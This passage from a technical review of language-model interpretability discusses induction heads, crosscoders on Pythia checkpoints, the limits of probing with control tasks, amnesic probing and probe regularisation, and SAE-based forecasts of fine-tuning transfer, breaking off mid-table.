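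They therefore tried to move one of the two events and see whether the other moved with it. A head chooses where to attend by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier token. They let each head mix a token's key with that of its predecessor:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, which lies between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can search for tokens by what came before them. One-layer models then learned to benefit from context, and deeper models did so earlier than before. This is much better evidence than the timing, although the change would also help any other mechanism that needs information about the preceding token. The most direct evidence comes from ablation: in small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit from context. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations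 on their largest models.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) overwrote chosen activations at every training step to study what makes the loss drop when it does, which ablating a finished model can't show. Their two-layer transformers had to label an image by finding a matching image earlier in the sequence. The loss stayed for a while at the level expected from guessing between the two labels shown in the sequence, then fell suddenly as induction heads formed. As with grokking, the sudden drop followed gradual changes inside the network. By holding parts of the computation fixed throughout training, they identified three smaller circuits that develop smoothly, and they propose that the interaction of these circuits produces the drop.

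The induction heads also compensated for one another's removal, as some components of GPT-2 small do. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, even though accuracy was 98% when it was the only head left in its layer.

### How a crosscoder follows one feature

Larger language models have no known algorithm from which to derive a progress measure, so researchers look for features that they can follow from checkpoint to checkpoint. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint doesn't work well for this, because feature 512 in one has no particular relation to feature 512 in another. A crosscoder reads the activations of all the checkpoints on the same token and produces one shared list of features f:

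f = ReLU( Σ E_c x_c + b )

x̂_c = D_c f + d_c

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, E_c and D_c are that checkpoint's encoder and decoder, b and d_c are constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstructions x̂_c and penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength times the size of its decoder column.

A feature has one activation on a given token but a separate decoder column for each checkpoint. The column's direction shows how the checkpoint represents the feature, and its length shows how strongly the checkpoint represents it. If the feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, a long column there would worsen the reconstruction and add to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. If a feature's columns have lengths of 0, 0.4 and 1.0 at three successive checkpoints, the feature appeared after the first and then grew stronger.

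A feature can be strongly present without affecting the task a researcher cares about. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore introduced a measure of its effect, which they tested on agreement between subject and verb. After "The octopi", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". They take the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, and define a feature's indirect effect (IE) as the increase in this difference when they set the feature to zero. A positive value means the feature was helping. To save compute, they estimate the effect from gradients. The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints:

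RelIE = |IE at checkpoint 2| / ( |IE at checkpoint 1| + |IE at checkpoint 2| )

If a feature's effects at two checkpoints are 0.1 and 0.3, the ratio is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. With three checkpoints, each one gets its share of the total. The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the effects, so Bayazit and colleagues apply it to the features with the largest effects. It also ignores their sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect didn't change.

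### What changed in Pythia after accuracy levelled off

Bayazit and colleagues applied this to Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with many public checkpoints. Its accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

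The checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens shared many of the 100 features with the largest effects, as expected from their similar accuracy. But other features mattered almost only at one of the two. A feature for words ending in "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so most of its effect came early. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so nearly all of its effect came late. In general, detectors for grammatical classes replaced detectors for particular word fragments.

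The multilingual model BLOOM-1B had similar accuracy after 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, but its most important features for different languages overlapped more at the later checkpoint, especially for languages written in Latin script. A researcher looking only at accuracy would miss this change in how the model shares knowledge between languages.

The plateau was in accuracy on one task, so these results don't show that features change while loss stays flat. Pythia's loss on general text was still falling, and Bayazit and colleagues attribute some differences between checkpoints to the higher loss of the earlier ones. The late features may also have made the model more confident in verbs it already got right, which would show up in their indirect effects but not in accuracy. Those effects are measured in log-probability differences, so plotting the average difference at each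 checkpoint would show whether it plateaued too.

The crosscoder also describes the late model less completely. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the middle layer's output with its reconstruction, cross-entropy rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 3%, 17% and 72%. The crosscoder's features therefore omit a good deal of what the final model computes, and some apparent differences between checkpoints could come from these omissions.

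To check that their measure tracks causal importance, they ablated the ten most important features for each type of sentence, one at a time, and compared the ratio of the damage at two checkpoints with the relative indirect effect. For three of the four sentence types, the rank correlations in Pythia-1B lay between 0.92 and 0.98. The correlations for decoder length, which measures only whether a feature is present, ranged from 0.32 to 0.94. So the late features influence the choice of verb and aren't just a by-product of continued training. The check can't show that the list of features is complete, and, as with induction heads, backups may hide the effect of removing a single feature.

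### A crowded first one percent

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the random starting weights and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same step, most features turned almost at right angles to their previous direction, then rotated much more slowly for the rest of training.

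Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 features for complexity and found that more complex features tended to peak later. The correlation was weak, at 0.31, and accounted for about a tenth of the variance. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. To estimate how features affect task scores, Ge and colleagues multiply each feature's activation by the gradient of the score, which approximates the effect of removing the feature.

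They interpret the turning point as a shift from learning simple statistics of text to learning features. The timing is consistent with this interpretation, but also with many others. Pythia processes about two million tokens per step, so step 1,000 falls in the middle of the rise in agreement accuracy that Bayazit and colleagues found. It is also close to step 1,430, where the learning rate finishes its initial increase and the weight updates are largest.

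*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found that features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. If that is a rate per step, the first 1% still accounts for only about 29% of all the turnover (40 / (40 + 99)), and most of it happened later. The paper also identifies about 50 long-lived features. Ablating them together across layers did far more damage than ablating the same number of other features, a difference that methods considering one feature at a time did not detect.

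The loss may also lag behind the features because of the last step in the computation. In *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), this step is the subject. A model turns its final hidden state h into a score for token v by multiplying it with that token's row w in a matrix called the unembedding, or readout. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

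so the output can improve because the hidden state changed, because the readout changed, or because both did.

He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights at 32 checkpoints and combined six measures of change into one score. In three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. To test whether the six measures lined up by chance, they shifted each one in time independently, which preserved each curve's shape but broke their alignment. The real alignment was stronger than the alignment in nearly all the shifted versions for Pythia (p = 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04), but not clearly so for OLMo-2-7B (p = 0.12). Researchers could use the same test to check whether an internal measure and the loss line up by chance, but it would not rule out a common cause such as the learning rate.

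By step 512, a linear probe could identify almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at random. The readout may have lagged behind the hidden states, or the information may have been in a form the model couldn't yet use. He and colleagues tested these explanations by decoding the hidden states of one checkpoint with the readout of another. For general text, the readout did lag. In Pythia-1B, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss on hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats. But for the verbs at step 512, no readout from an intermediate checkpoint did better than chance, so the probe had detected the information before it was in a form that any of these readouts could use.

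He and colleagues then changed the readout's timing directly. They trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned: a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, or four times the normal rate. The typical readout feature peaked at step 128 in the slowest model, step 64 in the normal one and step 32 in the fastest. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest model's loss was 2.08 nats below the slowest model's, but after 10 billion tokens all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Halving the period over which the learning rate rises didn't move the typical peak, so that schedule probably doesn't set the readout's timing in these small models. Each setting was run only once. The readout also holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

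## Does probing accuracy show what a model uses or transfers?

In Pythia, a probe for whether a subject was singular or plural scored almost perfectly before the model could use that information to choose a verb. People cite high probing scores as evidence for three increasingly strong claims: that a classifier can read a property out of the model's activations, that the model uses the property, and that the property helps the model after fine-tuning on another task. Researchers can establish the first claim by checking how much of the score the probe could have got by memorising. They have to intervene on the model to establish the second. Probing scores are a poor guide to what helps after fine-tuning when there is plenty of fine-tuning data, and a better one when there is little.

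### Reading a property out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure a probe's capacity to memorise. Their control task for parts of speech gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Cat" might be a verb in every sentence and "run" a preposition. The tags occur in roughly their usual proportions but have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can beat guessing only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

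selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained encoder made of LSTMs, with 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

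The probe with 1,000 hidden units gets 92.8% on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% on real ones is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that the probe uses this. A probe on an untrained LSTM over ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes a trained network from a random one.

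The same problem would affect a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning. If probing accuracy for parts of speech falls, the model may have lost some grammatical information, or its representations may just make individual words harder to recognise. A control task would help separate these explanations, because accuracy on random tags should also fall if the model lost information about word identity.

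*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same random tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model got 74.5% on random tags. This made it seem the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, but it also depends on how easily the probe can read word identity from the network.

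*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe, rather than by accuracy. Memorised tags need a long description even when accuracy is high. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites an example from that work in which a probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the message was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Pimentel and colleagues object that the result depends on which probes are assumed in advance to be simple.

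They propose Pareto probing, which plots accuracy against complexity for many probes and keeps only the Pareto optimal ones, meaning that no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the curve, up to some maximum complexity, summarises how well the representation does across that range. They measure complexity by the size or rank of a linear probe's weights, or by how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels.

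For easy properties, even these curves suggested that fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, encodes more grammar than BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this odd result to the task. When they replaced it with full dependency parsing, where the probe has to work out which word each word in the sentence depends on, encoders that take context into account did much better than those that don't. Parts of speech, the property in the TX-Ray claim, are therefore a poor choice for showing that a network has learned grammar.

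A control is most useful when it targets a shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Patching success depends partly on how early the state occurs in the written reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only the state's position. The controls therefore shuffle labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

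### Removing what the probe found

Even a selective probe shows only that a property can be read from the model's representations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses such properties to predict words. They removed the information used for probing and checked whether the predictions got worse.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from BERT's output vectors.
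2. Project the vectors so that they no longer vary along the directions the classifier used. For one direction u of length 1, this replaces each vector h with h − (h·u)u.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, remove its directions too, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the remaining vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how far its accuracy falls.

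Each round removes about as many directions as the property has labels. Removing 12 coarse parts of speech took 22 rounds, which eliminated 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions. As a baseline, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probing accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, targeted removal |
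|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can read but the model doesn't use at this stage. A probe finds phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information slightly improves word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

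They also report that probing accuracy has no correlation with a property's importance (p = 0.871), and many later papers cite this finding. The rank correlation between probing accuracy and the total loss in word prediction, calculated from the table, is −0.09. But the table has only six properties, so a correlation would need to be almost 0.9 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The total loss also includes damage that random removal would do. Dependency labels look like the most important property, with a loss of 87 points, but removing 738 random directions causes a loss of 82. If one counts only the loss beyond random removal, the correlation rises to 0.58. That isn't significant either, so the six properties can't settle whether probing accuracy tracks importance in general, though they do show that a probe can score highly on a property the model doesn't use.

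In those tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. Elazar and colleagues repeated them with the word hidden, as in BERT's pretraining, where the intact model gets 57% right. Removing either the dependency labels or random directions lowered accuracy to 4.67%, so by their criterion there is no evidence that BERT uses the labels. Coarse parts of speech still mattered, mostly for grammatical words. Removing them lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% (in one sentence BERT replaced "and" with "rotate"), but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

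The best layer for probing also differed from the layer where removal did the most damage. When the word was hidden, probes could read coarse parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing that information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. A researcher who picked the layer with the highest probing score would have missed layer 3.

The method can delete too little or too much. It deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property that Elazar and colleagues had removed. It can also delete other information that is correlated with the property. To check for this, they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the removal had also deleted other information.

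### Probes that point in the wrong direction

Amnesic probing removes everything a series of probes can find about a property. Many researchers instead train a single probe and treat its weights as the direction in which the model stores the property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), this can be a direction the model does not use.

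Their explanation follows from the formula for linear regression. Split the activations into uncorrelated directions. The weight that the probe gives to each is

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the property, var is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, a direction with almost no variance can get a huge weight from a tiny chance covariance. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 2 and a variance of 4, and another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01, and the probe points along the first.

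Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the model has to supply the decade. They trained probes to predict the birth year from the activation at the end of the name. Then they paired people, for example one born in the 1920s with one born in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction to get the birth year, its answer should move towards the 1980s. For comparison, they also trained a direction on the results of such swaps, regardless of how well it predicts the year.

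| Direction | Variance in birth year left unexplained | Mean squared error after the swap, in decades |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 7% | 13.7 |
| Probe with the best penalty | 25% | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on swaps | 69% | 6.4 |

The directions that predict birth year best are the worst at changing the model's answer. Without any intervention, the error is 13.7. The regularised probe roughly halves this error and comes close to the direction trained on swaps, with an angle of 26° between the two. For the unregularised probe, the angle is 85°. Increasing the penalty beyond its best value made the swaps less effective again.

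For Llama, ordinary validation would have shown that the unregularised probe was worse, because its error on new people was 0.38, against 0.28 for the regularised probe. Validation would not have revealed the problem in a second experiment, on a small transformer that predicts symbols from a hidden process with three states. On held-out sequences, the unregularised probe predicted the network's estimate of the hidden state ten times better than the regularised one, but steering with it had practically no effect. A single direction accounted for 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight, although the activations varied along it by only about a billionth of a unit.

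Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty using the same swaps they used to judge the result, which favours the regularised probe. The advantage is probably small, because they chose among only about a dozen candidates, none of them trained on swaps. A more serious limit is that they tested one language model and only probes for continuous quantities, whereas most probes sort examples into classes.

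### Which features a probe's weights pick out

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. The prompts instruct the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. To find which features carry the probe's effect, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to it, as estimated from gradients. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

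They then removed "shared" features, which were near the top of both rankings, and compared the effect with removing equally many "probe-only" features. Over five samples of the data, with 23 features in each set, shared features flipped 10.5% of the answers, probe-only features 5.9%, and random ones 1.0%. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Sets of exactly 16 features allow more comparisons:

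| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Shared features have an advantage because they are selected using the model's own output. This can't fully explain why they flipped more answers, since the features with the largest gradients did no better than the most aligned ones. The random set is a weak baseline because few features of a sparse autoencoder are active on any given prompt, so removing 16 at random changes almost nothing. The most aligned features are a better comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's size, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but flipped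 only half as many answers.

The results support probing more than the title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect them. The probe also produced the most effective set of features, once Tiwari and colleagues took into account how active each feature is. Identifying the important features from the geometry of the weights, without checking whether they ever fire, did not work. It would also be wrong to call the shared features a mechanism for lying, because 86 of the 90 answers that flipped in one test went from "True" to "False", and the model became less accurate.

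Tiwari and colleagues left out a second kind of probe, logistic regression, because versions with similar accuracy gave the largest weights to different features, a problem that applies widely. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the penalty, but the unregularised version and the most heavily regularised one shared only about four of their 30 highest-weighted features. We can't tell from accuracy which of these lists describes the model, if either does.

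An intervention can fail to show that a model uses some information even when the model does use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which have separate pathways for understanding images and generating them. Removing a direction tied to image generation hurt the models' performance on text-only spatial problems more than on logic problems, by 17 and 8 percentage points. Probes could also read spatial information in the understanding pathway, but removing directions there caused general damage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this pathway is not the causal one, but the models may use the spatial information there in a form too entangled with other abilities to remove on its own.

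### Probing scores and fine-tuning

All these interventions leave the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them, so a layer could be useful for a new task even if its current output reveals nothing about that task. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) compared probing accuracy with how much each layer helps fine-tuning. They kept the first k of BERT's 12 layers, randomized the weights of the rest, and fine-tuned the entire network. They repeated this for every k to measure how much each additional pretrained layer contributes. They also trained a linear probe for the same task on each layer of the original model.

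Probes on the first six layers scored close to chance on all three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. Yet with plenty of fine-tuning data, keeping only those layers and resetting the others gave large gains over a network with no pretrained layers. Using probing scores to decide which layers to keep would have meant discarding some of the most useful ones.

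The network with six pretrained layers differs from the linear probe in two ways. The new layers on top can compute things the probe can't, and the pretrained layers can change. Training new layers on top of six frozen pretrained layers would show which difference matters more.

Tamkin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000, 5,000 and 500 fine-tuning examples (the grammar task had too few for the largest size). The smaller the dataset, the more closely each layer's contribution followed its probing score. They suggest that probing is like fine-tuning with no data, since the pretrained weights don't change, while fine-tuning with enough data can overwrite those weights completely. A small dataset allows only a few updates before the network overfits, so the network has to rely on what its layers already compute.

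They also shuffled the order of BERT's layers before fine-tuning. Performance dropped almost to that of a randomly initialised network, although every pretrained weight was still there. Much of what transfers therefore depends on how the layers work together, which a probe on a single layer's output can't measure.

### Where linguistic information goes

Probing is better suited to describing, after the fact, how fine-tuning changed a model. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned three similar encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on six GLUE tasks. They then probed every layer for parts of speech and other linguistic properties, and checked selectivity to rule out memorisation by the probe.

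After fine-tuning, the linguistic information in BERT remained intact up to layer 9 on most tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet it began to decline at layer 5, and in the highest layers accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. The models' neurons showed a similar difference. Durrani and colleagues ranked all neurons by their weights in a probe for parts of speech, then trained new probes on only the top 5% or the bottom 5%. Before fine-tuning, probes on the bottom 5% of XLNet's neurons reached 91.2% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, they reached 10.3%, while probes on the top 5% still reached 94.7%. For BERT's bottom 5%, accuracy barely changed, from 94.9% to 94.6%. Fine-tuning had concentrated XLNet's information in fewer neurons, and in both XLNet and RoBERTa the most informative neurons were now mostly in lower layers.

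These numbers complicate the idea that fine-tuning erases knowledge. In TX-Ray, Rethmeier and colleagues inferred that supervision had erased about half of their encoder, because that share of its neurons was no longer the most active for any token. In XLNet, many neurons lost their information about parts of speech, but a small share of the network still held nearly all of it. Counting changed neurons would therefore show a large loss, while probing the most informative neurons would show almost none. Both results would be correct, because the two methods measure different things. TX-Ray's network is a much smaller LSTM, so it may not have kept the information in a small share of its neurons as XLNet did.

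Durrani and colleagues also found that higher layers kept linguistic information after fine-tuning on three of the tasks but lost it after fine-tuning on the other three. They infer that some tasks depend on this information more than others, but dataset size could also explain the difference. The three tasks that preserved the information have only a few thousand training examples each, while the others have tens or hundreds of thousands. With identical training settings, the larger datasets mean many more updates, and Tamkin and colleagues found that more updates weakened the match with probing. Fine-tuning on samples of the same size from each task would separate the two explanations.

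To test whether the tasks need the linguistic information, they removed either the top six or the bottom six layers. RoBERTa's score on judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without its top layers and to 61.6% without its bottom ones. BERT's score fell to 81.2% without its top layers and to 78.4% without its bottom ones. This fits their account, in which RoBERTa's linguistic information is in its lower layers and BERT's is spread across the network. But removing the bottom layers also removes everything else they compute, so amnesic probing on the fine-tuned models would be a more direct test.

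Information that a trained predictor can read may also not show up in distances between networks, which measures like TX-Ray's rely on. Truong trained small transformers on modular addition and described each checkpoint by 15 numbers, such as the spread of its weights. Within a training run, these numbers helped predict how a checkpoint would respond to a temporary increase in weight decay. Truong then used distances based on these numbers to look for checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. This improved the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo versions, which shuffled the relevant information between runs, did at least as well. A trained predictor can give most weight to the few numbers that matter, but a distance also includes the irrelevant ones.

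### When probing agrees with causal tests

Probing is still used because it has practical advantages. One pass of text through the model supplies the activations for any number of probes, whereas every ablation needs its own run. A probe also tests a hypothesis that the researcher stated beforehand, such as that a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, whereas a researcher reading TX-Ray's word lists looks for a theme afterwards and can nearly always find one. Negative results are also useful. Elazar and colleagues treat probing as the first step before removing any information, because a model can't use information that isn't there. However, a linear probe can miss information in a nonlinear form, so a score at chance makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the model uses the information.

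Probes and interventions tend to agree when the model's weights stay fixed, the probe can't get its score from word identity or position, and the activations vary substantially along the probe's direction. Regularisation helps with the direction, but the penalty that gives the best predictions is usually not the one that works best under intervention. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by intervention. Choosing it on one set of examples and testing it on another would remove the bias in their comparison. The test should intervene on the whole direction, or on features chosen for their activity as well as their alignment, and the intervention should do more damage than removing an equally large random part of the activations. The truth probe in Gemma met most of these conditions, and removing its direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers.

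How well probing accuracy predicts transfer depends most on the amount of fine-tuning data. A layer's probing score is a reasonable first guess at how much the layer will contribute when the model is fine-tuned on 500 examples, but not on 50,000. After fine-tuning on that many, a researcher has to probe the model again to find out what it contains.

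## Can internal features forecast the effect of fine-tuning?

Researchers can test a measure of transfer by computing it before fine-tuning and comparing it with what fine-tuning does. The outcome is an ordinary performance score, so the test doesn't require a known correct explanation. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro) tried this with features from a sparse autoencoder. Its method identifies many of the features that fine-tuning will change. The evidence that it also forecasts performance is weaker, because it comes from a few school and university subjects, and one of them, engineering, has a large influence on the result. Measures of distance between whole networks have passed similar tests when the networks differed a lot, but did poorly on the hardest tests.

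### From worked examples to a score

A model can learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Zhang and colleagues assume that such examples shift the same features as fine-tuning on them would. This lets them calculate their SAE-based Transferability Score (STS) from the original model alone.

First, they run the model on questions from the fine-tuning data, with and without worked examples in front. They keep the N features whose activations change most:

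D = the N features j with the largest average of ( hⱼ(examples, x) − hⱼ(x) )²

Here x is a question and hⱼ(x) is the activation of feature j. N is 100 in the main experiments, and the prompt contains two worked examples.

They then measure how strongly another domain, such as law, engages those features. One version of the score adds up their activations on the domain's questions x̃:

STS_act = average over x̃ of Σ hⱼ(x̃), for j in D

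The other version measures how much the features respond to five worked examples from that domain:

STS_ICL = average over x̃ of Σ ( hⱼ(domain examples, x̃) − hⱼ(x̃) )², for j in D

Suppose worked maths examples change the activations of three features from 1 to 4, from 2 to 2.5 and from 0 to 2. The squared changes are 9, 0.25 and 4, so with N = 2 the method keeps the first and third features. If their activations are 3 and 1 on engineering questions but 0.2 and 0.1 on law questions, STS_act is 4 for engineering and 0.3 for law. The method therefore forecasts that fine-tuning on maths will change performance more in engineering than in law.

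### Whether the method finds the right features

The main experiments use LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with long written solutions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and recorded which features changed. The 100 that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, and 57 of them were among the 100 the method had picked beforehand. The autoencoder has 28,672 features, so two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average. The overlap was 62 when they fine-tuned on code and 57 on conversations about health. For maths, the overlap was much lower when they used the model's raw activations instead of the autoencoder's features.

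These numbers don't show whether the match is specific to the subject. Some features may react to any long, step-by-step answer and would then appear on every list. One test would be to compare the features identified from code examples with those that change during maths fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the features are specific to maths. They had a language model label each feature as maths, code or dialogue, based on the ten samples that activated it most. Of the 100 features the method picked, 93% were labelled maths. The top 500 included 63% of a sample of maths features but only 7% of a sample of code features. If the maths sample is typical, the autoencoder has at most about 790 maths features (500 / 0.63), less than 3% of its features, so a random selection would contain far fewer than 93% maths features. But with only three labels available, the labelling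 model could easily have labelled a feature for careful reasoning in general as maths, because the maths samples are full of such reasoning.

They also tested the features by setting the ones that fine-tuning had changed most to zero. This quickly lowered the model's maths accuracy, while zeroing random features did little harm. Random features are a weak baseline, as in the Gemma experiment by Tiwari and colleagues. Features that are equally active on maths questions but that fine-tuning didn't change would be a better baseline.

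In another experiment, they froze the model and trained only five small added layers, each fed by 3,000 features. Accuracy on a maths test rose from 74.7% to 76.9% with the features the method had picked, but fell to 74.0% with random features. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.3%, so the picked features were enough to achieve about a third of its gain.

Comparing features before and after fine-tuning also assumes that a feature keeps its meaning when the weights change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) makes the same assumption in a study of Gemma 3 1B, on the grounds that the autoencoder stays fixed. Keeping the autoencoder fixed ensures that any change in its output comes from the model's activations, but a given feature may not represent the same thing after fine-tuning.

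Experiments on pruned models are often encouraging about this kind of reuse. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that an autoencoder trained on the original model worked only slightly worse on the pruned model than one trained on the pruned model itself. But Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report a result suggesting that good reconstruction is a poor test of whether features still do the same job. Removing half of Gemma 3 1B's weights with the pruning method Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so the model had practically stopped working. Yet an autoencoder made for the intact model left only 2.4% of the variance in the pruned model's activations unexplained. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than this pruning did.

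Borobia and colleagues also trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random seeds. Fewer than 4% of the features in one had a close match in another. Zhang and colleagues would therefore probably get a different list of 100 features if they retrained their autoencoder from another seed. Their score adds up activations over the whole list, so it might hardly change, but checking this would require retraining the autoencoder several times.

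### How well the score forecasts performance

To test the forecasts, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIMO and measured how their accuracy changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They then calculated the correlation between the score and the size of the change, ignoring its direction. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the correlation, calculated from their published accuracy changes, for a "score" that is 1 for engineering and 0 for every other subject.

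| Model | STS_act | STS_ICL | Engineering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
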